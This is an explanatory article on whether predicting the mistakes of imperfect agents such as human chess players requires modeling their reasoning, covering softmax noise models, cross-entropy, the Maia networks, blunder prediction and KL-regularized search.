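# Predicting the mistakes of imperfect agents, and whether it requires modeling how they think

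## Why is knowing an agent's goal not enough to predict its mistakes?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess player, a shopper, or a computer program. One common way to predict what an agent will do is to work out what would best serve its goal and expect that. This is goal-based prediction, and it works poorly on agents that are bad at achieving their goals. A beginner at chess wants to win as much as the world champion does, but knowing this doesn't help predict which bad move the beginner will play. Predicting mistakes takes more than knowing the goal, and one suggestion is that it requires reproducing the agent's thinking.

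### Predicting from the goal

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the method with a chess computer. An opponent can predict the computer's next move by finding the most rational one, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and whatever information the machine has. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and taking it doesn't require claiming that the machine really has beliefs and desires. The opponent could instead work through the machine's program or, in principle, trace the electricity through its circuits, but Dennett thought both were hopeless for the best machines of his day.

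Knowing a strong agent's goal can be enough to predict the result even when it isn't enough to predict the moves. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart and would guess the same next move for either, yet he expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict each turn but knows where they will end up.

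Chess ratings let us predict how well a player will score against an opponent without predicting any of the moves. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes the Elo scale, on which a bright beginner has a rating of about 1000, a good club player 1600, a master 2200 and a contender for the world title 2800. The expected score (1 for a win, one half for a draw) depends only on the gap between the two ratings. For a player $d$ points ahead, it is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, which comes to 0.99997 for the contender against the beginner.

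Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a thought experiment to separate predicting a player's moves from predicting whether it will win. An observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strength that the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably just bad. Most human players fall somewhere in between. An odd move by a club player may be a deep idea or an oversight, and knowing that he wants to win is not enough to tell which.

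Dennett admitted that his goal-based predictions were "vulnerable to design weaknesses and lapses". In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich challenged him on this point with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back the wrong change. When a prediction fails, Dennett advises looking first for missing information or an unexpected aim. Perhaps the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or wants to cheat. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at sums. Goal-based prediction cannot give this obvious explanation because it assumes an ideally rational agent, who could not be bad at sums.

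Knowing an agent's goal helps less with prediction as the agent's skill falls, because the goal identifies good actions but gives little information about which bad one the agent will choose. An observer who can find the few good moves in a position can largely predict an agent that reliably finds them too, but an agent that misses them could make many different mistakes. Weaker players seem harder to predict even for networks that learn from human games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the larger of two versions of one such network, Maia-3, correctly predicted 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800, though only 58.0% by those above 2800. Weak players may vary more from one another, so these figures do not show that the network models them less well.

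### Adding noise to the goal

The usual repair keeps the goal and adds randomness. Stating it takes two terms. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability for each possible action. An error distribution says how often an agent makes each particular mistake in each situation, as opposed to how often it errs overall. The standard noisy policy is softmax choice, which makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its value:

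$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)/T}}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of action $a$, the sum runs over all available actions, and the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise. The agent almost always takes the best action when $T$ is near zero, and its choices become closer to uniformly random as $T$ grows. Many papers, including *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), write $\beta$ for $1/T$ and call the assumption Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula it uses.

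*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a good argument for softmax as a default when an observer knows only how well an agent does on average. Of all the policies that reach that average, softmax has the greatest entropy, which means that it spreads the agent's choices most widely and assumes nothing more about the agent. But an observer who can predict particular mistakes knows more than the agent's average performance, and softmax has no way to represent that extra knowledge.

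Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, but players at a certain level only ever choose three of them.

| Move | Chance of winning afterwards | Share of players who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.60 | 50% |
| Quiet second-best move | 0.58 | 10% |
| Tempting capture | 0.40 | 40% |
| Any of the other 27 | | 0% |

A blunder, by the definition in *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a network that imitates players of different strengths, is a move that costs more than 10 percentage points of winning chance compared with the best one. The capture costs 20 points, so it is a blunder. The quiet move costs 2. Under softmax choice the ratio of their probabilities is

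$$\frac{P(\text{capture})}{P(\text{quiet})} = e^{(0.40-0.58)/T} = e^{-0.18/T},$$

which is below 1 at every positive temperature. Among the players the ratio is 4. Turning the temperature up brings the two probabilities closer together and never reverses them. A negative temperature would reverse them, but it would also put the capture above the best move, which is wrong too.

Replacing softmax with another kind of noise doesn't help either if the noise treats all moves alike. Random-utility models, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions as an alternative, add a random error to each move's value and choose the move with the largest total. If the errors are drawn independently from one distribution, the better of two moves is still chosen at least as often as the worse one. The capture can be chosen more often than the better quiet move only if the errors are larger for captures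 or lean in their favor, and the noise model then includes a theory of what fools this player.

Real chess games also show that knowing the goal is not enough to predict mistakes, though averages can hide this. In *London Calling* (2018), Regan tested softmax choice on 10,289 positions from an 1883 tournament, using a strong chess engine to value the moves. He set the noise so that the model chose the engine's top-ranked move as often as the players had, 47.34% of the time. The model then predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns per move, but the players actually lost 0.270, so it got the distribution of their mistakes wrong. Averaged over the whole tournament, players did choose the second-ranked move more often than the third, and the third more often than the fourth, as softmax predicts.

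In a single position, players may choose a worse move more often than a better one. Regan's earlier essay *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) looks at an opening position that 911 recorded games had reached. Players chose the engine's top move in 683 of them. Nobody played its second choice, a knight move that gives up 0.18 pawns, while 91 players chose its sixth, a pawn move that gives up 0.30. The opening is well known, as Regan points out, so memory of earlier games must explain some of this pattern, but a model that uses only the values of the moves cannot produce it.

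Studies outside chess have found the same limit. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of simulated investors, separates random errors from biases that push decisions in a consistent direction. Softmax choice describes only the random errors. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan found environments where softmax choice predicted people's actions no better than a random baseline.

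An observer who misunderstands why an agent makes mistakes can also misjudge its goal. In a small grid world from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can see only a few steps ahead and the other reward is too far away for it to see. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, when it may be worth far less.

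### Measuring a prediction

*Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, describes move-matching accuracy as the standard measure for predictors of human play. This is the share of positions in which a model's top prediction is the move the person played. It is easy to understand, but it barely measures how well a model predicts mistakes. In the invented position, any predictor that ranks the best move first scores 50%, whatever probabilities it gives to the other 29 moves.

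Cross-entropy uses all the probabilities. Each time a player moves, the predictor incurs a penalty of $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had given to that move, and cross-entropy is the average penalty. Lower is better. A predictor that knows the true distribution averages

$$0.5\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.4\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.4} \approx 1.36 \text{ bits.}$$

A second predictor is given only the best move and the fact that players find it half the time. It assigns probability 0.5 to that move and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the 29 other moves, so each gets 1/58. Its penalty when a player errs is $\log_2 58 \approx 5.86$ bits, and its average penalty is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5.86 \approx 3.43$ bits. Both predictors incur exactly one bit when the player finds the best move, so the whole gap of about 2.07 bits between their averages comes from the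 mistakes.

Softmax choice predicts poorly here even if we let it ignore the 27 moves that nobody plays. At a temperature of 0.1, it gives about 51% to the best move, which is nearly right, but 42% to the quiet move and 7% to the capture, for an average score of 2.15 bits. Raising the temperature keeps improving the score, until it reaches 1.58 bits when the three moves are equally likely. Softmax therefore fits this player best by treating him as if he had no goal, even though he finds the best move half the time.

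Cross-entropy also penalizes false confidence. Regan tried to fix the ordering failure with a quantity he calls swing, which marks moves that look good early in an engine's search but turn out badly. With swing included, the model could rank a trap above the best move, and in many cases it correctly predicted that the player would fall for it. Its overall statistics looked 5 to 10 times sharper than before. But in the opening position above, it gave its minimum probability, one in 100 million, to a rook move that 94 players had chosen, which is a penalty of about 26.6 bits each time. Regan compares such a model to a box of stopped watches. If you draw one at random for each runner in a large race, the spread of readings may match the spread of real times, although no watch has measured anything. Similarly, a model can get the rate of every class of error right and still be useless for predicting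 the next move.

People vary when they face the same situation, so even the true distribution scores 1.36 bits and 50% accuracy in the invented position. The best score any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) shows why the ceiling matters with the example that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting stock prices but a very poor result in predicting the movements of the planets. The paper estimates the ceiling by table lookup, recording what people did in each situation and predicting from that record.

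Chess rarely allows this because few positions recur often enough, and those that do, as Regan notes, are mostly openings that players know from books. The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has, since one with each player's past games might beat 50% here. Estimates of the ceiling can also be too low, which makes a model look more complete than it is. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds this downward bias in estimators for brain recordings.

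### Whether, which and how

Predicting whether an agent will err is a different task from predicting which error it will make, and both differ from finding the steps that led to the error. The first can be fairly easy. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, researchers found that one more blunder among five available moves affected the error rate about as much as 600 Elo points. Counting the available blunders doesn't require a theory of the player, but it doesn't predict which one he will choose. Similarly, cutting an engine's thinking time until it errs as often as a club player doesn't predict which errors the player will make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia network, says there is no particular reason such an engine should become more human-like.

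We can know which error is likely without knowing the steps that lead to it. The 40% who make the capture may have stopped looking before the opponent's reply, seen the reply but misjudged the position after it, or followed a rule of never refusing a free piece. All three explanations are consistent with the 40% figure, but they lead to different predictions in other positions, such as those where the free piece is safe to take but only a long calculation shows it.

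The thesis that predicting mistakes requires modeling thought has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, an accurate predictor must simulate the agent's reasoning by going through something like the same steps. In the weak version, it needs information about the reasoning's limits, such as how far ahead the agent looks, but can store that information in any form. The strong version matters much more because, if it is true, training a model to predict people might create inner optimizers, which are processes inside the model that themselves search for actions serving some objective.

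Dennett's example of two robots, which Stich retells, makes the strong form appealing because it suggests that an agent's errors reveal its program. The robots, Ruth and Sally, both stand in for a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as anyone likes. Sally produces the same actions with a different program, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. The example shows that a different program may err differently, but it does not rule out a third robot that makes Mary's errors without using any of her reasoning, perhaps by working from a long record of what she has done. Such a record would satisfy the weak form almost trivially, so the serious test is predicting errors in situations the record does not cover.

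Regan's swing model is hard to place between the two. It uses the values an engine assigns to moves at shallow and deep levels of search, a few numbers fitted to players of a given rating, and no other knowledge of chess. This seems to be information about a limit, because it describes how attractive a move is to someone who stops looking early. But the shallow values come from a program that searches a few moves ahead, and a defender of the strong form could call that search a crude simulation of the player.

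## Does a weakened chess engine make human mistakes?

If weak players make mistakes because they stop looking ahead too early, an engine that stops searching early should make the same mistakes. Chess sites have long weakened engines this way to give amateurs an opponent they can beat. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the Maia team tested whether such engines also choose the same moves as people. This tests goal-based prediction with reduced competence, since a weakened engine still plays to win but plays less well.

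### Weakening two engines

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site whose players had an average rating of 1525. The team made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set had 10,000 games between players in the same band. The team dropped the fastest kinds of game, the first five moves by each side (which many people play from memory), and any move where the player had under 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions in each set.

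An engine that plays like a 1300-rated person should match the moves of 1300-rated players best and do worse on stronger or weaker players. The team tested 15 versions of Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, with search depths from 1 to 15 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). None fit this pattern, because every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves. The strongest versions predicted best for players of almost any rating, although they play far better than those players.

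Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, can instead be weakened by using a copy saved earlier in training. The engine learns by playing against itself, starting from random moves, so earlier copies play worse. The best of eight copies matched 46% of human moves, but none did much better at one rating than at another. One copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

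The team's Maia networks share Leela's design but are trained by imitation learning. For each rating band, the team trained a network on 12 million human games to predict the move the person played next, good or bad. Maia does not search through future moves. It takes the current board and the last six moves by each side, and gives a probability for every legal move. Each network best predicted the moves of players near the rating it was trained on, usually one band higher.

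| Model | Best accuracy | Rating band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 half-move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 half-moves deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest copy | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest copy | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, 1100 network | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, 1500 network | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, 1900 network | 52.9% | 1900 |

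Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network on 1100-rated players, matched 46% of moves, as many as the best engine managed at any rating.

The team concluded that engines gain and lose strength in a direction "largely orthogonal" to the human one, and the rates at which the models choose the same move support this. The Maia networks for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players agree in 65% of positions, while the weakest and strongest versions of Leela, taken from different points in its training, agree in only 28%. The 1100 network agrees with the strongest Leela in 57% of positions but with the weakest in only 32%, so weakening Leela makes its moves less like a weak human player's.

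The likely reason is that engines and beginners lack different abilities. Beginners often leave a piece where the opponent can simply take it, but a Stockfish that searches five half-moves ahead rarely does, because it still checks short sequences thoroughly. An early copy of Leela plays almost at random, whereas even a beginner usually takes back a piece after losing one.

The study covers only these two ways of weakening an engine. A better description of human limits might still work, as Regan's swing model did for some traps.

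### Rating as an input

A skill-conditioned model takes the player's rating as an input. The original Maia does this only roughly, because it consists of nine separate networks and the user picks the one closest to the player's rating. The networks were trained separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. For example, they may predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next level will miss it, and players at the level after that will find it again.

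*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. Each rating band has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The network first turns the board into features, in the same way for every player. It then uses both players' embeddings to weight these features, so its predictions for the same board can differ between a 1200-rated and a 1900-rated player. Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%.

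Maia-2, the single network, is also more consistent across ratings. The probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia networks. On average, it matched 53.3% of human moves, while the best original network matched 51.4%. A version trained only on Maia's data still matched 52.7%, so most of the gain came from the new design. Cross-entropy fell from about 2.22 to 2.03 bits.

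Maia-3, the network from *Chessformer*, uses only two rating embeddings, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. It mixes them to represent a player with rating $k$:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The network therefore represents a 1500-rated player as 70% weak and 30% strong, which carries no more information than the rating itself. It gets no description of what weaker players overlook, so it has to learn from the games how mistakes change with skill.

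The Maia-3 team compared models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. In the table, Allie is a larger network that learns from sequences of moves, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters | Earlier moves as input | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes | No |
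| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | Yes | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes | Yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million | Yes | No |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No | No |
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million | No | No |

Some of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 comes from seeing earlier board positions. Without them, the small version of Maia-3 drops from 55.4% to 54.0%. The original Maia also gained about 3 points from earlier moves in the 2020 tests, but this comparison lists its score without them.

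### Predicting blunders

Move-matching accuracy counts obvious recaptures and terrible blunders equally. When the Maia team sorted moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning, the models tended to be less accurate on worse moves. Every Maia network was still more accurate than every version of Leela across almost the entire range, including blunders.

Accuracy counts only a model's top prediction, so it misses cases where the model considered a blunder likely but another move likelier. Tang and colleagues also compared probabilities, and found that Maia-2 usually gave the move actually played a higher probability than the 1900 Maia network did. Its advantage was larger for blunders than for the best moves.

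The Maia team also trained a separate network to predict only whether the next move would be a blunder. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from Lichess games that Stockfish had analyzed. The test set held 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Board only | Board plus ratings, clock times and engine evaluation |
|---|---|---|
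| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Convolutional network based on AlphaZero's design | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest learned from only about 3 million moves, which may explain part of its low score. The extra inputs raise the best network's score by 4 points, but not all of that gain comes from knowing the player's skill or time, because the engine's evaluation makes some cases easy. For example, a player with a 5% chance of winning cannot lose the 10 percentage points that define a blunder.

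The team also tried using the Maia networks to predict blunders, but the specialized networks did far better. In principle, adding up a move predictor's probabilities for all the blunders gives the chance that the player will make one, but this requires an engine to identify the blunders, and any errors in the individual probabilities carry over into the sum.

Blunders are easier to predict for a group than for one person. For positions that had come up more than 10 times, the team predicted whether over 10% of the players had blundered, and their best network was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that grouping people averages out some of the noise. But these positions come almost entirely from openings and endgames, so the group result is not strictly comparable with the result for individual players.

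### Skill, time and difficulty

The difficulty of a position can be a much better predictor of blunders than the player's rating. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) compared skill, time and difficulty as predictors of error. They used endgames with at most six pieces on the board, for which a database called a tablebase gives the result under perfect play, so they didn't need to rely on an engine's estimates. They counted a move as a blunder if it made that result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw.

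Their main measure of difficulty was blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. They tested their predictors on 600,000 moves from amateur games, half of them blunders. The earlier figure of 600 Elo points comes from this study.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
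| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Ratings and time added nothing once the predictor had the measures of difficulty.

The researchers also gave people a version of this task in an online quiz, where 720 participants saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, while the model scored 79%, mostly from blunder potential. The participants could imagine what they might overlook in the player's place, which the model could not do. But the model had the tablebase's perfect count of the blunders, so the quiz does not show that imagining the player's reasoning is useless.

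A very simple noise model describes the overall blunder rates quite well. Suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If the blunder potential is $\beta$, then

$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

The best fit was about $c=15$ for the amateurs and $c=100$ for a separate set of games by top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, these values give a blunder rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. The model is goal-based prediction with added noise, and it works here because it only has to predict whether a player blunders. It gives every blunder in a position the same probability, so it cannot predict which one the player will choose.

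The model fails in some positions even at predicting whether a player errs. If greater skill means a higher $c$, the formula implies that stronger players blunder less often in every position where a blunder is possible. But Anderson and colleagues found common endgames in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The stronger players already had a forced win, so they weren't taking a calculated risk. Perhaps they had learned a rule that usually works but fails in these positions. A model that treats skill as a single quantity that reduces errors everywhere can't predict this pattern.

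The study may also understate the importance of skill. Blunder potential ranged from very low to very high, while most of the amateurs were rated between about 1200 and 1800, and a factor that varies less tends to predict less. When the researchers held the position fixed, in 25 endgames that had each produced over 500 blunders, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and adding time left raised this to 63%.

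### Predicting one person

Players with the same rating can make different mistakes, so a model that learns from a player's own games should predict that player better. An early attempt to adapt Maia to individuals improved its predictions only with about 5,000 games per player, and made them worse with 1,000. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games per player.

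The researchers first trained Maia-2 on a set of prototype players with long records, spread evenly across the ratings, and gave each player a separate embedding. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar play and averages their embeddings as a starting point. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that embedding. With 20 games, move-prediction accuracy rose from 51.5% for the ordinary Maia-2 to 53.2%, and with 500 games it reached 53.7%.

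The same 20 games are enough to identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy. Personal style is therefore easy to recognize over hundreds of moves, though knowing it helps only slightly in predicting a single move.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous grandmasters, including Fischer and Kasparov, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The small gain may be due to the method rather than to the grandmasters. The paper trained the new embeddings without the prototype stage, and accuracy also rose by only about half a percentage point when the 2025 study skipped that stage for ordinary players.

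Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style because it penalizes natural variation in a person's play, so they compared the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's. This comparison distinguished the grandmasters from one another. But a model can match the overall distribution without predicting individual moves, as Regan illustrated with his stopped watches. The version with search came closest to the players' overall distribution but matched only 26.3% of their moves. The researchers acknowledge that some of the apparent improvement may come from search smoothing out the distribution.

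### How much of the rest is noise?

Maia-3 fails to match about 43% of moves, and the noise ceiling means that no predictor could match all of these. The Maia-3 team suspects that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players because they choose moves in ways that are easy to model but too inconsistent to predict. The team thinks there is more room for improvement with strong players, who are more consistent but whose reasoning is harder to model. In support of this, the team found that enlarging the network helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones.

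This ceiling is a guess based on where the improvements slowed, since the team did not measure how often players repeat their choices. Some of the apparent noise may be missing information, because adding earlier board positions helped most with weak players, for whom a larger network had helped least. The team thinks these positions reveal something about the player. The gain from 20 of a player's own games also supports this explanation, because it shows that some of the variation within a rating band comes from stable differences between people.

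Better descriptions of how people choose moves might also improve predictions. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, report that a simple model using textbook principles, such as castling early and keeping the queen back, predicts intermediate players better than Maia. Their evidence covers only openings, where textbook advice probably matters most. They also trained the model to judge whether a player had made a particular candidate move, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with move-matching accuracy.

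Even if accuracy does stop near 50% for weaker players, the probabilities that models give to particular blunders could keep improving.

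## Does adding search improve predictions of human moves?

Chess players look ahead before they move, so a network that predicts their moves might do better if it looked ahead too. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the Maia team found that adding tree search with a standard engine's settings clearly reduced accuracy. Jacob's team used different settings and found that search made the Maia networks more accurate. Whether search helps depends on how closely it stays to the imitation network's own predictions.

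### How the search works

Jacob's team used Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero uses. It needs a policy, written $\tau$, and an estimate of how the game will end from any position. A Maia network supplies both, having learned them from human games. The search then runs a number of playouts, 50 in these tests, and each playout has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search picks a move by the rule below, then picks a reply by the same rule, and continues until it reaches a position it hasn't seen before.
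2. The network estimates the value of that position.
3. The search adds this estimate to the running average for every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

In position $s$, the rule picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the move's average value so far and $N(s,a)$ is its visit count. The $Q$ term favors moves that have led to good positions. The other term favors moves that people are likely to play, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. After the last playout, the predicted probability of each move is its share of the visits.

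The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search is pulled toward the imitation network, which is the anchor policy here. When $c$ is very large, visits follow the network's probabilities, so the search changes almost nothing. When $c$ is close to zero, nearly all visits go to the move with the highest estimated value. The table gives move-matching accuracy in percent.

| Players predicted | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
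|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improves predictions for every group when the pull is strong and worsens them when it is weak. This probably explains the Maia team's result, since engine settings are chosen to win games. Go engines that don't use human games do much worse. Three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program, matched about 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

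Adding search improves predictions for 1100-rated players by only 0.2 points. That gain may be close to zero, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.1 and the gain comes from the best of five settings. For 1900-rated players, the gain is 1.1 points.

Search also improved the predicted probabilities. Jacob's team calculated smooth probabilities from the search's values instead of using visit shares, which would give an unvisited move probability zero and an infinite penalty if someone played it. At the best settings, cross-entropy fell by 0.7% for 1500-rated players, 1.5% for 1900-rated players and 2.1% for Go professionals.

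### The objective behind it

The effect of the pull is easier to see in the formula that Jacob's team used for their later algorithms, which they call piKL. The predictor chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average value of the chosen moves. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from the anchor policy $\tau$, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes this divergence more heavily.

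At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ must therefore equal the same number $\mu$ for every move:

$$v(a) - \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) = \mu.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives $\tau(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}$ times a constant, and the constant follows because the probabilities add up to 1:

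$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{v(b)/\lambda}}.$$

If the anchor gives every move the same probability, this is softmax choice with temperature $\lambda$. A human anchor fixes softmax's main defect because it can give a tempting mistake a high starting probability, some of which remains after search.

The invented chess position from earlier shows how this works. Here the anchor is the true share of players who choose each move.

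| Move | Chance of winning | Anchor | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Quiet second-best move | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Tempting capture | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the formula still gives the capture a higher probability than the better quiet move, which softmax could never do. Below about 0.13, it makes the same error as softmax and predicts that the quiet move is more likely.

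Search makes the prediction worse in this example, raising cross-entropy from 1.36 to 1.51 bits at $\lambda = 0.2$, because the anchor was already correct. It can help only if the anchor gives too little probability to good moves. Suppose the imitation network overestimates how many players fall for the trap, and gives 0.35 to the best move, 0.10 to the quiet move and 0.55 to the capture. The same formula changes these to 0.54, 0.14 and 0.31. Cross-entropy falls from 1.43 to 1.39 bits, and the top prediction switches from the capture to the best move, which raises accuracy from 40% to 50%. The gains in chess and Go suggest that imitation networks tend to make this error with good moves that take some calculation to find.

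Tree search solves a slightly different problem. As Jacob's team explains, it approximately maximizes value with the divergence measured in the opposite direction, from $\tau$ to $\pi$:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) - \lambda \sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\mu - v(a)},$$

where $\mu$ is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the true shares as anchor and $\lambda = 0.2$, the answer is nearly the same as before: 0.66 for the best move, 0.12 for the quiet move and 0.23 for the capture. The two versions separate when the pull is weak. At $\lambda = 0.05$ tree search still gives the capture about 9%, while piKL gives it 1%, because piKL cuts a bad move's probability exponentially. Jacob's team did not find the choice of direction critical in practice.

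For tree search, $\lambda$ is roughly $c/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ playouts, so a longer search with the same $c$ moves further from the anchor. With 50 playouts and values measured as winning chances, $\lambda$ is about 0.36 for $c=5$ and about 0.14 for $c=2$.

### Stronger players and slower games

Jacob's team suggests that search improves predictions more for stronger players because they plan more deeply and notice smaller differences in value. Search also helped each Maia network more when the network was predicting players rated higher than those it had learned from. Adding search therefore changes a network's predictions in somewhat the same way that gaining skill changes a player's moves.

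Search also improved predictions more when players had more time to think. For 1900-rated players, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. The second figure is uncertain by about half a point, but the same trend appeared among 1500-rated players.

Search also made the networks play better. The strongest Maia network plays hundreds of Elo points below the 1900-rated players it imitates. With search at $c=2$, it scored 88% against the version without search and also predicted those players' moves better. An imitation network can therefore match most of the moves people play and still be weaker than they are, because it occasionally plays a blunder that they would have checked and rejected.

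### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so the value of an order depends on what the others have ordered. Ordinary tree search assumes that players take turns, so Jacob's team built piKL-hedge for this game and tested it on no-press Diplomacy, the version without conversation.

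On each turn, an imitation network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The algorithm then simulates the turn 512 times. In each round, every player draws orders from a current policy, and a value network trained on human games scores the outcome. The policy for the next round is

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value that action $a$ would have earned against the orders the others have drawn so far, and $\kappa$ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. When $\kappa$ reaches zero, this is the earlier solution again, the anchor probability times $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. The final prediction averages the policies from all the rounds.

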